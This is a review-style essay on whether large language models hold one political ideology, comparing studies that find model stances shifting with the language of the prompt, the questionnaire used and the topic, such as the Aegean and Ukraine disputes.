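# Language-dependent and topic-dependent stances as evidence against a single model ideology

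## What would it mean for a language model to have one ideology?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in response to a written prompt. Researchers have asked these models many political questions, often from questionnaires written for people, and used the answers to place each model on a political scale, usually left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models in role-played political scenarios over several turns, placed seven of eight models between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). People tend to summarize such results by saying "this model is left-wing". That description treats political lean as a property of the model, which should appear again when the questions are about other issues or are asked in another way.

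A model's stance on an issue sometimes reverses when the question is asked in another language. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 disputed issues, and where an issue concerned particular countries, they also asked in those countries' languages. When asked which side is justified in the dispute between Greece and Türkiye over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave answers that favoured Greece in Greek and Türkiye in Turkish. Across the seven issues that set countries with different languages against each other, the stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. But in 118 of the 216 pairings of a model with an issue, the answer stayed on the same side under every change of prompt that the researchers tried.

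If a model's answers depend on the language, a score from an English questionnaire describes how the model answers in English. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) draw that conclusion from tests in English, Spanish and French in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They argue that such audits measure outcomes that depend on the language and the questionnaire, not a political attribute that is independent of language. Even which of two models is further left can change with the language. If a model's answers all shift to the right in French, it still has a political position in French, but if some shift left and others right, an overall score may describe none of them well.

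### From base model to assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training that shape a language model's answers. Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. To predict the next line of a politician's speech or a forum quarrel, the model has to reproduce how that speaker thinks and talks, so it can continue text in many political voices. In the second stage, post-training, developers supply dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, or persona, from the many that the model learned to simulate, though they are unsure how complete this explanation is.

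A political lean could enter during pre-training or post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines OLMo 3, a model with public training data, at successive stages of training. The researchers used 239 policy statements from voting-advice applications, which match voters with parties before elections. They wrote each statement in 72 versions and drew 30 answers to each version. Across eight policy areas, the base model leaned in the same directions as its post-trained successors, but more weakly and less consistently. The lean was probably weaker partly because base models follow instructions poorly. Still, in this one model family, post-training seems to have strengthened a lean that was already there.

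### Stance, context and ideology

A stance is which side a model's answer favors on a contested question, and how strongly. The strength can vary widely while the side stays the same. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had three models rate statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, on a scale from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (most pro-Russian). The pooled answers favored Ukraine in every language, but they ranged from about −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The Aegean case differs because the side itself changed.

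Ceron and colleagues also include consistency in their definition. On their scale, a model scores near +1 or −1 on a policy if it firmly takes the same side across all the rewordings and repetitions, and near 0 if its answers keep switching sides.

Context means everything about a prompt other than the issue, including the language, the wording, the answer format, any role the prompt assigns, and who seems to be asking. Small changes in context may be enough to change the stance a model expresses. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same English text, a 2019 statement by Ukrainian civil-society groups, and asked for an analysis once in Russian and once in Ukrainian. The Russian output described the signatories as a "quasi-elite" that puts itself in place of the people's mandate. The Ukrainian output described them as a pro-Western civic elite restraining power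 from below. Smirnov ran only one session per language, so some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

The standard treatment of ideology in political science goes back to *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes held together by "constraint". Static constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other opinions from one of them. In Converse's example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security, the public pension programme, is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalising industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income tax. Dynamic constraint is how likely a change in one opinion is to require changes in others.

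Constraint comes in degrees, and Converse found little of it in most voters. Among candidates for the US Congress in 1958, the average correlation between positions on different domestic issues was .53, compared with .23 in a cross-section of the electorate. Between domestic and foreign issues, the average was .25 for candidates and .11 for the electorate. Most of these voters had opinions that could have been averaged into a score, but a voter's score would have been a poor guide to their opinion on any particular issue. Similarly, a model's left-of-centre average may be a poor guide to its stance on a particular issue.

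Converse thought that logic explains little of why people hold certain ideas together. People mostly learn from others which ideas go together. The Shakers, for example, combined celibacy and plain dress with an enthusiasm for labour-saving machines, which surprises visitors who know the Amish. A model trained on human text could learn such combinations as regularities in the text, but it lacks the pressures that keep people roughly consistent. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) list these pressures as the discomfort of holding conflicting views, loyalty to a group, and the damage to one's reputation from being seen to waver. They regard any consistency in a model as an unintended by-product of its training.

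Aldahoul and colleagues, who compare 43 models with American voters, legislators and judges, define a model's ideology by its behaviour alone. A model has an ideology to the extent that its answers to repeated political questions form a fairly stable pattern, which researchers can locate in the same space as human political actors. Political scientists similarly infer legislators' ideology from their votes. Aldahoul and colleagues describe a model as having a "family of conditional response distributions", one for each role, instruction and setting, rather than a single hidden position for researchers to estimate. In what follows, ideology means an organised political outlook that links positions on different issues. When applied to models, the term describes behaviour and doesn't imply conviction.

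Converse measured constraint by correlating answers across people, so his method does not apply directly to a single model, which is only one respondent. To get the variation they need, researchers can either compare different models or change the context in which one model answers. Changing the context is closer to the dynamic form of constraint, because researchers can switch the language and, if one answer changes, check whether the others change with it.

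Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a related test on beliefs about facts. They took 500 cases in each of three fields, including patients who might have kidney disease, and asked a range of models 16 different questions about each case. From some of a model's answers they inferred one number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and adding a second number did not detectably improve them. A single number fitted weaker models' answers much less well. But all 16 questions concerned the same unknown fact, whereas an ideology has to connect answers on different issues, such as taxes, immigration and policing. The result therefore does not carry over to politics, but researchers can use the same method there to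 decide whether a hidden variable is worth assuming, by checking whether it predicts answers they have not yet used.

### Three accounts and one formula

One formula covers the main possibilities. Let i stand for an issue and c for a context, and score answers so that negative numbers are left and positive numbers right:

answer(i,c) = m_i + a_i(t + d_c) + g_ic + noise

Here m_i is the issue's baseline, the answer to expect from a respondent in the middle of the political axis. All nine models in the study by Alali and colleagues agreed that women should have the same rights as men, which probably reflects the baseline more than any model's lean. The weight a_i is how strongly answers on the issue depend on the axis. It should be large for tax policy and close to zero for the ownership of Aegean islands, at least on a left–right axis. The model's overall lean is t. The common shift d_c is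 how far a context moves the model along the axis, which changes its answers on every issue that has any weight there. The issue-specific shift g_ic is the context's effect on one issue in particular. Noise is the variation between runs of an identical prompt.

If d and g are both close to zero, the model has a fixed ideology. Its answers in different languages differ about as much as repeated answers in one language, and a careful questionnaire in English is enough to measure that ideology.

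If d is sizeable and g small, the model's ideology changes with context, but its positions on different topics shift together. A researcher who knows how switching to French changes its answers on taxation can predict the change on welfare. This is still constraint in Converse's sense.

Where g is large, different cues trigger different responses, so a researcher has to test each issue in each context. The Aegean reversal is an example if the axis is left–right, because the answer on an issue with no weight on that axis can change only through g. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared English with Chinese prompts and American with Chinese models, and its results hint at the same dependence on issue and context on a larger scale. The language of the prompt mattered most on issues about China, particularly sovereignty and human rights, while the model's country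 of origin was the better predictor on American governance and foreign policy.

A single account of ideology may not fit every model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that the choice of Swiss national language hardly mattered for GPT-5.4 and Claude but changed the effective politics of Mistral and Llama.

A small example shows why an average is not enough to tell a moving ideology from a patchwork. It ignores noise and compares a model's English scores on three issues, each with weight 1, with two possible sets of French scores.

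| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| French, case A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| French, case B | −4 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

In both cases the average moves from −2 to −1, so an audit that reports only averages would show the model one point further right in French. That describes case A well, because every issue moved by +1, which makes d equal to 1 and every g equal to 0. In case B the changes are −2, +3 and +2. If d is again their average, 1, the issue-specific shifts are −3, +2 and +1. Issue 1 moved further left, and issue 2 crossed from left to right.

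The average also depends more on the choice of questions in case B than in case A. Dropping any one issue from case A leaves the French average at −1. In case B, dropping issue 2 gives a French average of −2, the same as in English, but dropping issue 1 gives +0.5. The choice of questions would therefore determine whether the model scored left or right of centre.

Squaring the changes lets us measure the difference between the two cases. In case B the squares add up to 17, of which the common shift accounts for 3, or about 18%. In case A the common shift accounts for the whole sum. Even 18% means little with so few issues, because if three issues moved independently and were equally likely to move left or right, the common shift would account for a third of the sum on average. With 60 issues that average falls to one sixtieth, so a serious test needs many issues.

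### What the answers alone cannot settle

Researchers cannot separate t from the baselines using one model in one context. A lean of −2 with baselines of 0 produces the English scores above, but so does a lean of 0 with baselines of −2 on all three issues. Researchers can address this by putting the same questions to other respondents, such as voters, legislators or other models, in which case "left-wing" means to the left of those respondents. They can also use the other respondents' answers to estimate the weights by factor analysis, a technique for finding a few hidden variables behind many correlated answers. Without the weights, a common shift is easy to miss. If the weights were 1, 0.5 and 2, a common shift of +1 would move the three issues by +1, +0.5 and +2, and a researcher who assumed equal weights would mistake these uneven changes for a patchwork.

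Test designers have known the problem of separating d from g for decades as a problem of measurement invariance. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way across groups or languages, and test designers look for items that break it. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that adding any constant k to the shift of the whole group, d_c, and subtracting a_i·k from the shift of each item, g_ic, leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the formula above.

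Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, work through a case with five items. The first three function identically in two groups, while the fourth and fifth have shifts of 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth item has no shift, the predicted answers stay the same, but the first three items appear to have shifts of −0.8, the fourth appears to have a shift of −0.2, and the second group's average on the trait rises by 0.8.

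To go further, the analyst has to adopt a convention. The calculation for case B assumed that g averages zero over the issues. Another common rule picks the d that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the issue-specific shifts. With equal weights, that d is the median change. For case B, this rule gives a common shift of +2 and issue-specific shifts of −4, +1 and 0, which suggests that the model moved right overall and issue 1 was an exception. Chen and colleagues show that, with equal weights, the median rule finds the true common shift whenever more than half of the items have no shift of their own. That is a fair assumption for an educational test whose items have already been checked individually, but there is no reason to make it in advance for a language model answering in French.

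Wallin and Huang point out that differences between items are the same under every convention, because adding a constant to every item doesn't change the gaps between them. In case B, issue 2 moved five points further right than issue 1, whatever one decides about d. If the issues have unequal weights, one first divides each change by the weight of its issue. Gaps of this kind that are larger than repeated runs produce are therefore solid evidence against a purely common shift.

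The absence of gaps is weaker evidence than it looks. In case A all three issues moved together, which would happen if the model's outlook changed. It would also happen if "strongly agree" sounded more extreme in French than in English and the model therefore chose milder options throughout. Questionnaires that mix left-worded and right-worded statements guard against some changes in answering style, such as a greater readiness to agree, which would push the scores on the two kinds of statement in opposite directions. A general drift toward milder answers is harder to detect, because in a model that starts out left on every issue it looks the same as a move to the right.

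## How far do general political scores move with the language of the questionnaire?

Most tests of how language affects a model's overall lean use the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives each respondent an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, both on a scale from −10 to +10. The statements cover subjects as different as taxes, spanking, abstract art and astrology, and respondents must answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used the website's official translations to test models in 14 languages.

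### How answers become a score

Each option on each statement is worth a fixed number of points. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social score, while one, on monopolies, counts towards neither. Levy Yeyati and colleagues add up the points and rescale the totals:

economic score = (points on the 18 economic statements) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (points on the 43 social statements) / 19.5 + 2.41

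The website keeps its scoring rule private. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it from the scores the site gave to 372 sets of random answers. A linear model fitted to 322 of the sets predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average. For a social answer, the figure is 0.47.

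A score near zero is hard to interpret under this system because respondents with moderate views score near zero, and random answers also average out to about zero. The smallest model Debevc and colleagues tested, the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, chose answers on the left or libertarian side half the time, as expected from random answering, so its central score is not evidence of moderate views.

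A respondent who answers "strongly disagree" to every statement gets an economic score of about 0 but a social score about 4.4 points from the centre. This is because agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the economic statements and right-wing on the other nine, while the social statements split 12 to 31.

### Five models in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the official English, Spanish and French versions to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Qwen-2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. They sent each statement in a separate request, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and the model had to reply with a single digit. They ran the whole questionnaire four times for each model and language, with some randomness in the model's choice of answer, and obtained 3,711 usable answers out of a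 planned 3,720. These are the average economic scores, where lower means further left:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.651 | −3.526 | −0.870 |
| GPT-4o | −5.683 | −5.745 | −6.620 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.714 | −5.808 | −7.433 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.276 | −6.276 | −5.964 |
| Mistral Large | −4.870 | −6.589 | −6.183 |

All 15 economic scores are left of centre. Fourteen of the 15 social scores are libertarian, and the exception, GPT-3.5 in French, is barely authoritarian at 0.307. So the broad description "left-libertarian" still applies when the language changes.

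Exact positions change with the language of the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 moved 4.78 points to the right between English and French. The scoring formula implies that its total on the economic statements rose from about −48 points to −10. No single economic statement can change the score by more than 1.38, so at least four of the 18 answers must have changed. The score alone does not show whether four or five answers flipped completely or all 18 softened a little.

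Qwen-2.5 moved by only 0.31 points, but its rank changed more than any other model's. It was the furthest left of the five in English, and in French only GPT-3.5 was further right. Four of the ten pairs of models swapped order between English and French, and three of those pairs include Qwen-2.5, mostly because the other models moved past it. The rankings change easily partly because the English scores are so close together, with an average difference of 0.575 points between two models. The three OpenAI models lie within 0.07 points of each other in English but are spread over more than six points in French. Anyone who compared them only in English would have concluded that all three generations had the same economic position.

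To measure the shifts, the researchers compared each model's answers to the same statements in two languages and added up the differences. They calculated each shift separately for the four runs, and the standard deviation never exceeded 1.09 points. To test whether the shifts depended on particular statements, they redrew the set of statements at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shifts. In 13 of the 30 comparisons (five models, two axes and three pairs of languages), at least the middle 90% of the recalculated shifts fell on one side of zero. Every shift that passed a stricter 95% test was more than twice its standard deviation across runs. Language therefore had an effect beyond noise on four of the models, but none of Qwen-2.5's shifts passed even the 90% test.

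Giving the questionnaire in French moved GPT-3.5 to the right and towards authoritarian answers, but it moved GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large to the left and towards libertarian answers. If French produces a common shift across issues, researchers have to estimate it separately for each model.

### Which statements moved

The movement between English and Spanish was uneven across statements. The five statements that moved most on the economic axis accounted for 57% of all movement on that axis, counting leftward and rightward changes alike, and the top five on the social axis accounted for 38%. If every statement had contributed equally, five would have accounted for 28% and 12%. Unequal scoring weights alone cannot explain the difference. Even if five economic statements had the largest weight that Debevc and colleagues found, the other 13 had the smallest, and all the answers moved by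 the same fraction of their range, those five would account for only 41%. Chance explains some of the remaining concentration, since statements chosen for having the largest changes are partly chosen for random variation.

A shift shared by all statements can also look patchy because the answer scale has only four steps. If a model's tendency moves slightly to the right on every statement, the recorded answer changes only where the tendency was already close to the border between two options. Only a few answers may change, but they all move in the same direction.

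GPT-4o's economic answers do not fit this explanation, because Spanish seems to have moved some of them left and others right, an issue-specific pattern that largely cancelled out in the average. The average moved by only −0.06 points between English and Spanish, but when the researchers redrew the statements, the middle 95% of the shifts ran from −1.4 to +1.6. If every statement had moved in the same direction or stayed still, all of these shifts would have had the same sign. Random variation is unlikely to explain such a wide range, since the shift's standard deviation across runs was only 0.38. Mistral Large looks more like a common shift. It moved left on the economic axis and towards libertarian answers on the social axis, and both results held up when the statements were redrawn.

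Another possibility is that French changed how firmly the models answered rather than which side they took. In French, GPT-3.5 moved towards the centre on both axes, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large moved away from it on both. GPT-3.5 was not simply guessing, because its answers to two different French translations correlated at 0.83. But its scores would still have moved towards zero if its answers depended somewhat less on what the statements said.

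### Does a translated questionnaire measure the same thing?

All of these comparisons assume measurement invariance between the language versions. Under the strict definition in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), respondents with the same level of a trait must have the same distribution of answers regardless of group. In the earlier formula for a model's answers, the baseline m_i (which test designers call the intercept) and the weight a_i (the loading) would have to be the same in every language. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

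Translation can change both the intercept and the loading. If a translator picks a harsher word, respondents with the same views will agree less often, which changes the intercept. If the translation changes what the statement is about, the loading changes. For example, one Compass statement is that charity is better than social security for helping the genuinely disadvantaged. In British usage "social security" means welfare benefits in general, but the literal French equivalent, *sécurité sociale*, mainly brings to mind public insurance, above all for health. A French respondent could reject the statement out of attachment to public health cover, which has little to do with choosing between charity and welfare payments.

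Comparisons of language models also assume that a test calibrated on people measures the same trait in a model. Sühr and colleagues argue that it may not, because nobody has shown that the loadings carry over. A formal test of invariance compares the estimated loadings and intercepts between groups, which requires far more than five models as respondents in each language.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore tested whether their results would hold with a different version of the questionnaire. They translated the English original into Spanish and French with DeepL, a machine translation service. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. Even so, 12 of the 13 robust shifts kept their sign and remained robust, and GPT-3.5's economic shift between English and French grew to 5.63 points. The researchers also checked the official Spanish statements for changes of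 meaning and flagged ten. Leaving those ten out did not change the sign of any robust shift between English and Spanish.

These checks make it unlikely that one translator's choices produced the main results. They are less informative about concepts that have no close equivalent, because two translators may well choose the same inexact term, such as *sécurité sociale*.

Rewording had larger effects. The researchers machine-translated each version into German and back, which changed the wording of 53 English, 57 Spanish and 59 French statements. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in French fell from 4.78 to 2.59 points but remained robust, while its 2.13-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared. Four of the five models now scored robustly further left in Spanish than in English, whereas only Mistral Large had done so under the official wording. Much of that change may have come from the English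 rewording, which moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. By comparison, switching from official English to official Spanish moved the economic score by 0.8 points on average, ignoring direction.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large scored further left on economics in Spanish than in English, and GPT-3.5's shift to the right did not reappear. Only Mistral Large showed a robust leftward shift in Spanish on both tests.

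*Same Model, Different Politics?*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), gave different results again. It averaged scores over six prompts, one neutral and five that assigned the model an Argentine political identity, and shuffled the order of the statements. Mistral's economic score barely changed in Spanish, while Qwen's moved 0.59 points to the right, although the versions of these two models may have differed from the later ones. Language matters in all of these tests, but which way Spanish moves a given model depends on how the questions are asked, so it is hard to treat any of the Spanish shifts as a stable trait of the model.

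### Evidence that opinions carry over between languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used the same 239 voting-advice statements as the tests of OLMo 3, with as many rewordings and repetitions, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They first checked whether each of 15 models kept its stance when they paraphrased a statement, swapped the answer options or changed the instructions, and whether it reversed its stance when they negated the statement. They compared languages only for the six models that passed at least half of the checks on average. They reduced each model's 516,240 answers per language to agreement or disagreement.

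No language differed significantly from English in overall left–right stance. The clearest exception on a single issue was that answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to expanding environmental protection than answers in English. When analysed individually, only three of the six models showed significant differences, on environmental protection and the welfare state. These shifts were small and confined to these issues.

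The tests of individual models could easily have missed modest shifts because they treated the answers in each language as a separate sample, even though the statements were the same. Answers vary a great deal from one statement to the next, and some policy areas had fewer than 20 statements, so this variation could hide a small but consistent difference between languages. Comparing the answers to each statement and its translation, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did, is more sensitive.

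Weeber and colleagues also recognized that similar answers in five languages might be a coincidence of training. To test whether the languages are connected inside a model, they retrained two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, on political statements in English only. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from the manifestos of parties in English-speaking countries and used direct preference optimization, a training method that presents pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They trained the left-wing version of each model to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones, and the right-wing version to do the reverse.

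After left-wing or right-wing training, the models' answers shifted by about the same amount in all five languages. Right-wing training had the larger effect, since both models started left of centre. After right-wing training, Llama 3.1's answers on the welfare state differed significantly between languages, but there was no significant difference in most policy areas. Training also affected the short opinionated statements the models were asked to write. The left-trained models produced the most left-leaning statements and the right-trained models the least.

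This is good evidence that political answers in different Western languages depend on something shared inside these models. It is weaker evidence about ideology, because the manifesto statements covered the same policy areas as the test, so the models did not have to generalize from, say, taxation to immigration. It also does not rule out differences between languages that existed before the training. If training shifts a model's position by the same amount in English and in French, any earlier gap between them remains.

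### Tests in 14 and 33 languages

Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the Political Compass in 14 languages. For each model and assigned role, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other features, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. Changing the language typically moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Widely used languages were not clearly more stable than others. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move a score about as much as French or German.

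Debevc and colleagues also told the models to answer as a libertarian left-winger, an authoritarian right-winger and so on. The language of the questionnaire seldom changed the order of these assigned ideologies. The researchers conclude that the models probably use one broadly shared political representation in every language, with small shifts from translation and word choice.

These shifts are close in size to those Levy Yeyati and colleagues found between English and Spanish, which averaged 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis. The two studies seem to disagree because Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare the shifts with the gaps between models, while the other study compares them with the much larger gaps between assigned ideologies. The five models of Levy Yeyati and colleagues score so close together in English that a shift of 0.8 points can easily reorder them.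 One Gemma 3 model, however, scored −7.42 on the economic axis when told to answer as a Marxist and +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire, and a shift of 0.8 points could not reverse that order. Keeping the order is also a fairly easy test of whether a model has a shared outlook across languages, because the model only has to understand the assigned role in each one.

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, found much larger movements. They machine-translated the test into 33 languages and gave it to 15 models. They also ran it in English while assigning the model one of 50 nationalities, for example by opening the prompt with "As an Italian citizen". They calculated each model's average position and the typical distance from it. The distance was 3.15 points when the language varied and 1.24 when the nationality varied. *Bias Beyond Borders*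 (2026) reuses this 50-country design and also covers more than 30 languages.

Some of that distance probably has little to do with politics. No model completed the test in more than 28 of the 33 languages, and the smaller Mistral model completed it in only 14. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, which Helwe and colleagues suspect may be due to a translation problem. A respondent who picked answers at random would typically score about 2.3 points from the centre under the scoring weights of Debevc and colleagues, so weak comprehension in some languages could produce much of the scatter. The average scores also suggest this, since they were closer to the centre across the 33 languages than in English with assigned nationalities.

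Helwe and colleagues also describe smaller models as having a more stable ideology, because their scores moved less than those of larger models from the same family. This finding has the same problem, since several of the smallest models had average scores close to zero across languages. A model that barely responds to the content of the statements has no clear position that could change between languages, so its stable scores may only reflect a weak political signal.

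### What could reconcile the results

Language choice may explain why Helwe and colleagues found larger shifts than the others, since they included many languages that the models handle poorly. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues and Weeber and colleagues both tested English, Spanish and French, so language choice cannot explain why their results disagree. Differences between the models tested explain only part of that disagreement. Weeber and colleagues dropped nine models that answered inconsistently, and such models might also vary more between languages. But they kept six models, including GPT-3.5, which moved furthest in French on the Compass, though the two teams may have used different versions of it.

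Averaging over models hides some of the movement. In the results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, GPT-3.5's economic score moved 2.13 points to the right in Spanish and Mistral Large's moved 1.72 to the left, but the average shift across all five models was only 0.05 points. The Swiss tests also suggest that the effect of language varies by model.

The questionnaire is the most plausible remaining explanation. Voting-advice statements are mostly about concrete policies, whereas many Compass statements are about morals or taste. Weeber and colleagues also averaged over 72 versions of each statement, which evens out the effects of particular phrasings. Averaging alone would probably not remove GPT-3.5's French shift, because the shift appeared under all three wordings that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tried.

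The answer scale may matter more. The Compass gives different points for "agree" and "strongly agree", while Weeber and colleagues counted only whether the model agreed. If French mainly changes how firmly a model answers, the Compass score will move but a count of agreement will not. Rescoring the Compass answers as plain agreement or disagreement would test this. If the French shifts then disappeared, they would be evidence of a change in how strongly the models answer, not in which side they take.

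Neither result rules out large reversals on particular issues. None of the 62 Compass statements names a country, so a model that favours Greece in Greek and Türkiye in Turkish could still get the same score in both languages.

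## Why do answers about wars, territory and governments depend on the language?

Few statements on the Political Compass divide people by language. French and English speakers both disagree among themselves about taxes, for example. But Greek texts about the Aegean islands tend to take Greece's side, and Turkish texts tend to take Türkiye's. If a model draws mainly on text in the language of the question, its answers on such territorial disputes could change with the language while its answers on taxes stay the same.

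### One war in 112 languages

Chupilkin studied the war in Ukraine with twenty statements in ten pairs. Each pair contains a Russian and a Ukrainian position on the same subject. In the pair on sanctions, for example, one statement calls Western sanctions against Russia unjustified and the other calls them justified. Three models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) rated their agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 scores. The measure for each language is a balance:

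balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

A model that fully accepted every Ukrainian position and fully rejected every Russian one would score −100. The subtraction cancels out any general tendency to agree, so if the models agreed ten points more with everything in Hindi, the Hindi balance would not change.

The pooled answers favoured Ukraine in every language, but to different degrees. The balance ranged from −70.49 in Ukrainian to −27.31 in Sango, with −53.87 in Swedish, −44.97 in Russian and −42.72 in Mandarin. Chupilkin describes some countries' balances as leaning towards Russia, but he means only that they are closer to zero than most.

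Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared these scores with public and government responses to the war. Countries with scores closer to zero tended to have more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries with survey data), less support for UN resolutions on the war (0.38 across 183 countries) and lower aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donor countries). The scores account for about half of the variation in aid, but only 15% of the variation in UN votes. Many countries share a language and so have identical scores, but the correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged those countries.

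Leaving out any one pair of statements barely changed the order of the countries, so the pattern does not depend on a single subject such as Crimea. This is weaker evidence that all ten subjects move together, because any two versions of the index share at least eight of their nine pairs. All the statements concern one war, so they cannot show whether a model that becomes less pro-Ukrainian in Mandarin also changes its answers on Taiwan or taxation.

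### Poor comprehension or a different view?

When a model doesn't understand the questions, its answers here average out to about zero, as they do on the Political Compass. Poor comprehension therefore moves the balance in the same direction as sympathy for Russia would. This matters most for languages with little text online, such as Sango.

The Central African Republic has the balance closest to zero of any country, at −38.25. Chupilkin cites a report by UN experts that Russian private military and security personnel supported its armed forces, and treats the overlap as suggestive. But the country's official languages are French and Sango, and the balance in Sango is −27. If the country's score is the average of the two, the French balance must be about −49, close to the average country's −47.92, and Sango alone would explain the country's extreme position. Even if the models' true balance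 in Sango were also −49, they would score −27 if they answered without regard to content a little under half the time. Mali, the Maldives and Laos are also near this end of the ranking, and their languages include Bambara, Dhivehi and Lao, which also have little online text.

Comprehension does not explain all of the differences, however. Russian and Mandarin have a great deal of text, yet their balances are 9 and 11 points closer to zero than the Swedish one. After Ukraine, the most pro-Ukrainian balances are those of Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland, and the languages of the three Baltic states have far fewer speakers than Russian or Mandarin. The correlation with aid is also hard to attribute to comprehension, because most donors are rich countries whose languages are well represented online. The differences between large languages and within Europe are thus probably political, while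 much of the apparent Russian lean in small African and Asian languages may not be.

Chupilkin's additional checks do not show how much comprehension matters. The correlations kept their direction without the countries that use English, French or Spanish, but the models handle those languages well, so a better check would remove the languages they handle badly. Looking separately at agreement with each side would not help, because a model that understands less will agree more with the Russian positions and less with the Ukrainian ones, as it would if its view had changed. Researchers could add pairs of true and false statements about uncontroversial facts. If the gap in agreement between the true and false statements also shrank by almost half in Sango, comprehension alone could explain the Sango result. This check would also catch bad translations, which are a real possibility because Chupilkin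 relied on automatic translation and automatic checks.

### When the side changes

Smirnov's comparison of Russian and Ukrainian is a small case study, with one conversation in each language, but it shows differences that a rating of agreement would miss. In each language, ChatGPT 5.2 translated the civil-society groups' statement, analysed its political meaning and then described the signatories. The two analyses agreed on the facts, including that the newly elected President Zelensky had won 73% of the vote, but differed on whether the groups could legitimately set conditions for an elected president. ChatGPT called this "ideological supervision" in Russian, but compared the groups to watchdogs in Ukrainian. Smirnov notes that the Russian version resembles how Russian state media write about Ukrainian NGOs.

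That seems to go further than Chupilkin's results, in which even the Russian answers clearly favoured Ukraine. One reason may be that an open-ended analysis leaves the wording open, and the Russian terms available for Ukrainian NGOs are often hostile. The subject was also different, and a text can disparage NGOs without defending an invasion.

Alali and colleagues asked models directly which side was justified in the war that began in 2022. Seven of their nine models could answer translated questions, and none of these changed sides when asked in Russian or Ukrainian. This fits Chupilkin's finding that the language affects how strongly a model answers on this war more than which side it takes.

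On other disputes, some models did change sides between languages. Alali and colleagues report reversals in 36.7% of cases, or 18 of the 49 pairings of these seven models with the seven disputes. Some of these may be noise. The researchers asked each question in three wordings, with some randomness in the answers, and took the majority. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models gave opposite answers to different wordings in English alone, so a reversal between languages there means little. The Aegean case is more convincing. All nine models sided with Greece in English, seven of them in every wording. One of those seven, GPT-4o-mini, favoured Türkiye in Turkish.

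Language mattered most where two language communities were on opposite sides. Across the 18 issues that Alali and colleagues translated, the seven models departed from their English stance in 30 of 126 cases. At least 18 of those 30 must come from the disputes translated into two languages, because whenever a model gives opposite answers in the two languages, at least one of them differs from its English answer. The researchers translated the other eleven issues, such as the treatment of workers in the Gulf states, into only one language, and these account for at most 12 changes in 77 cases.

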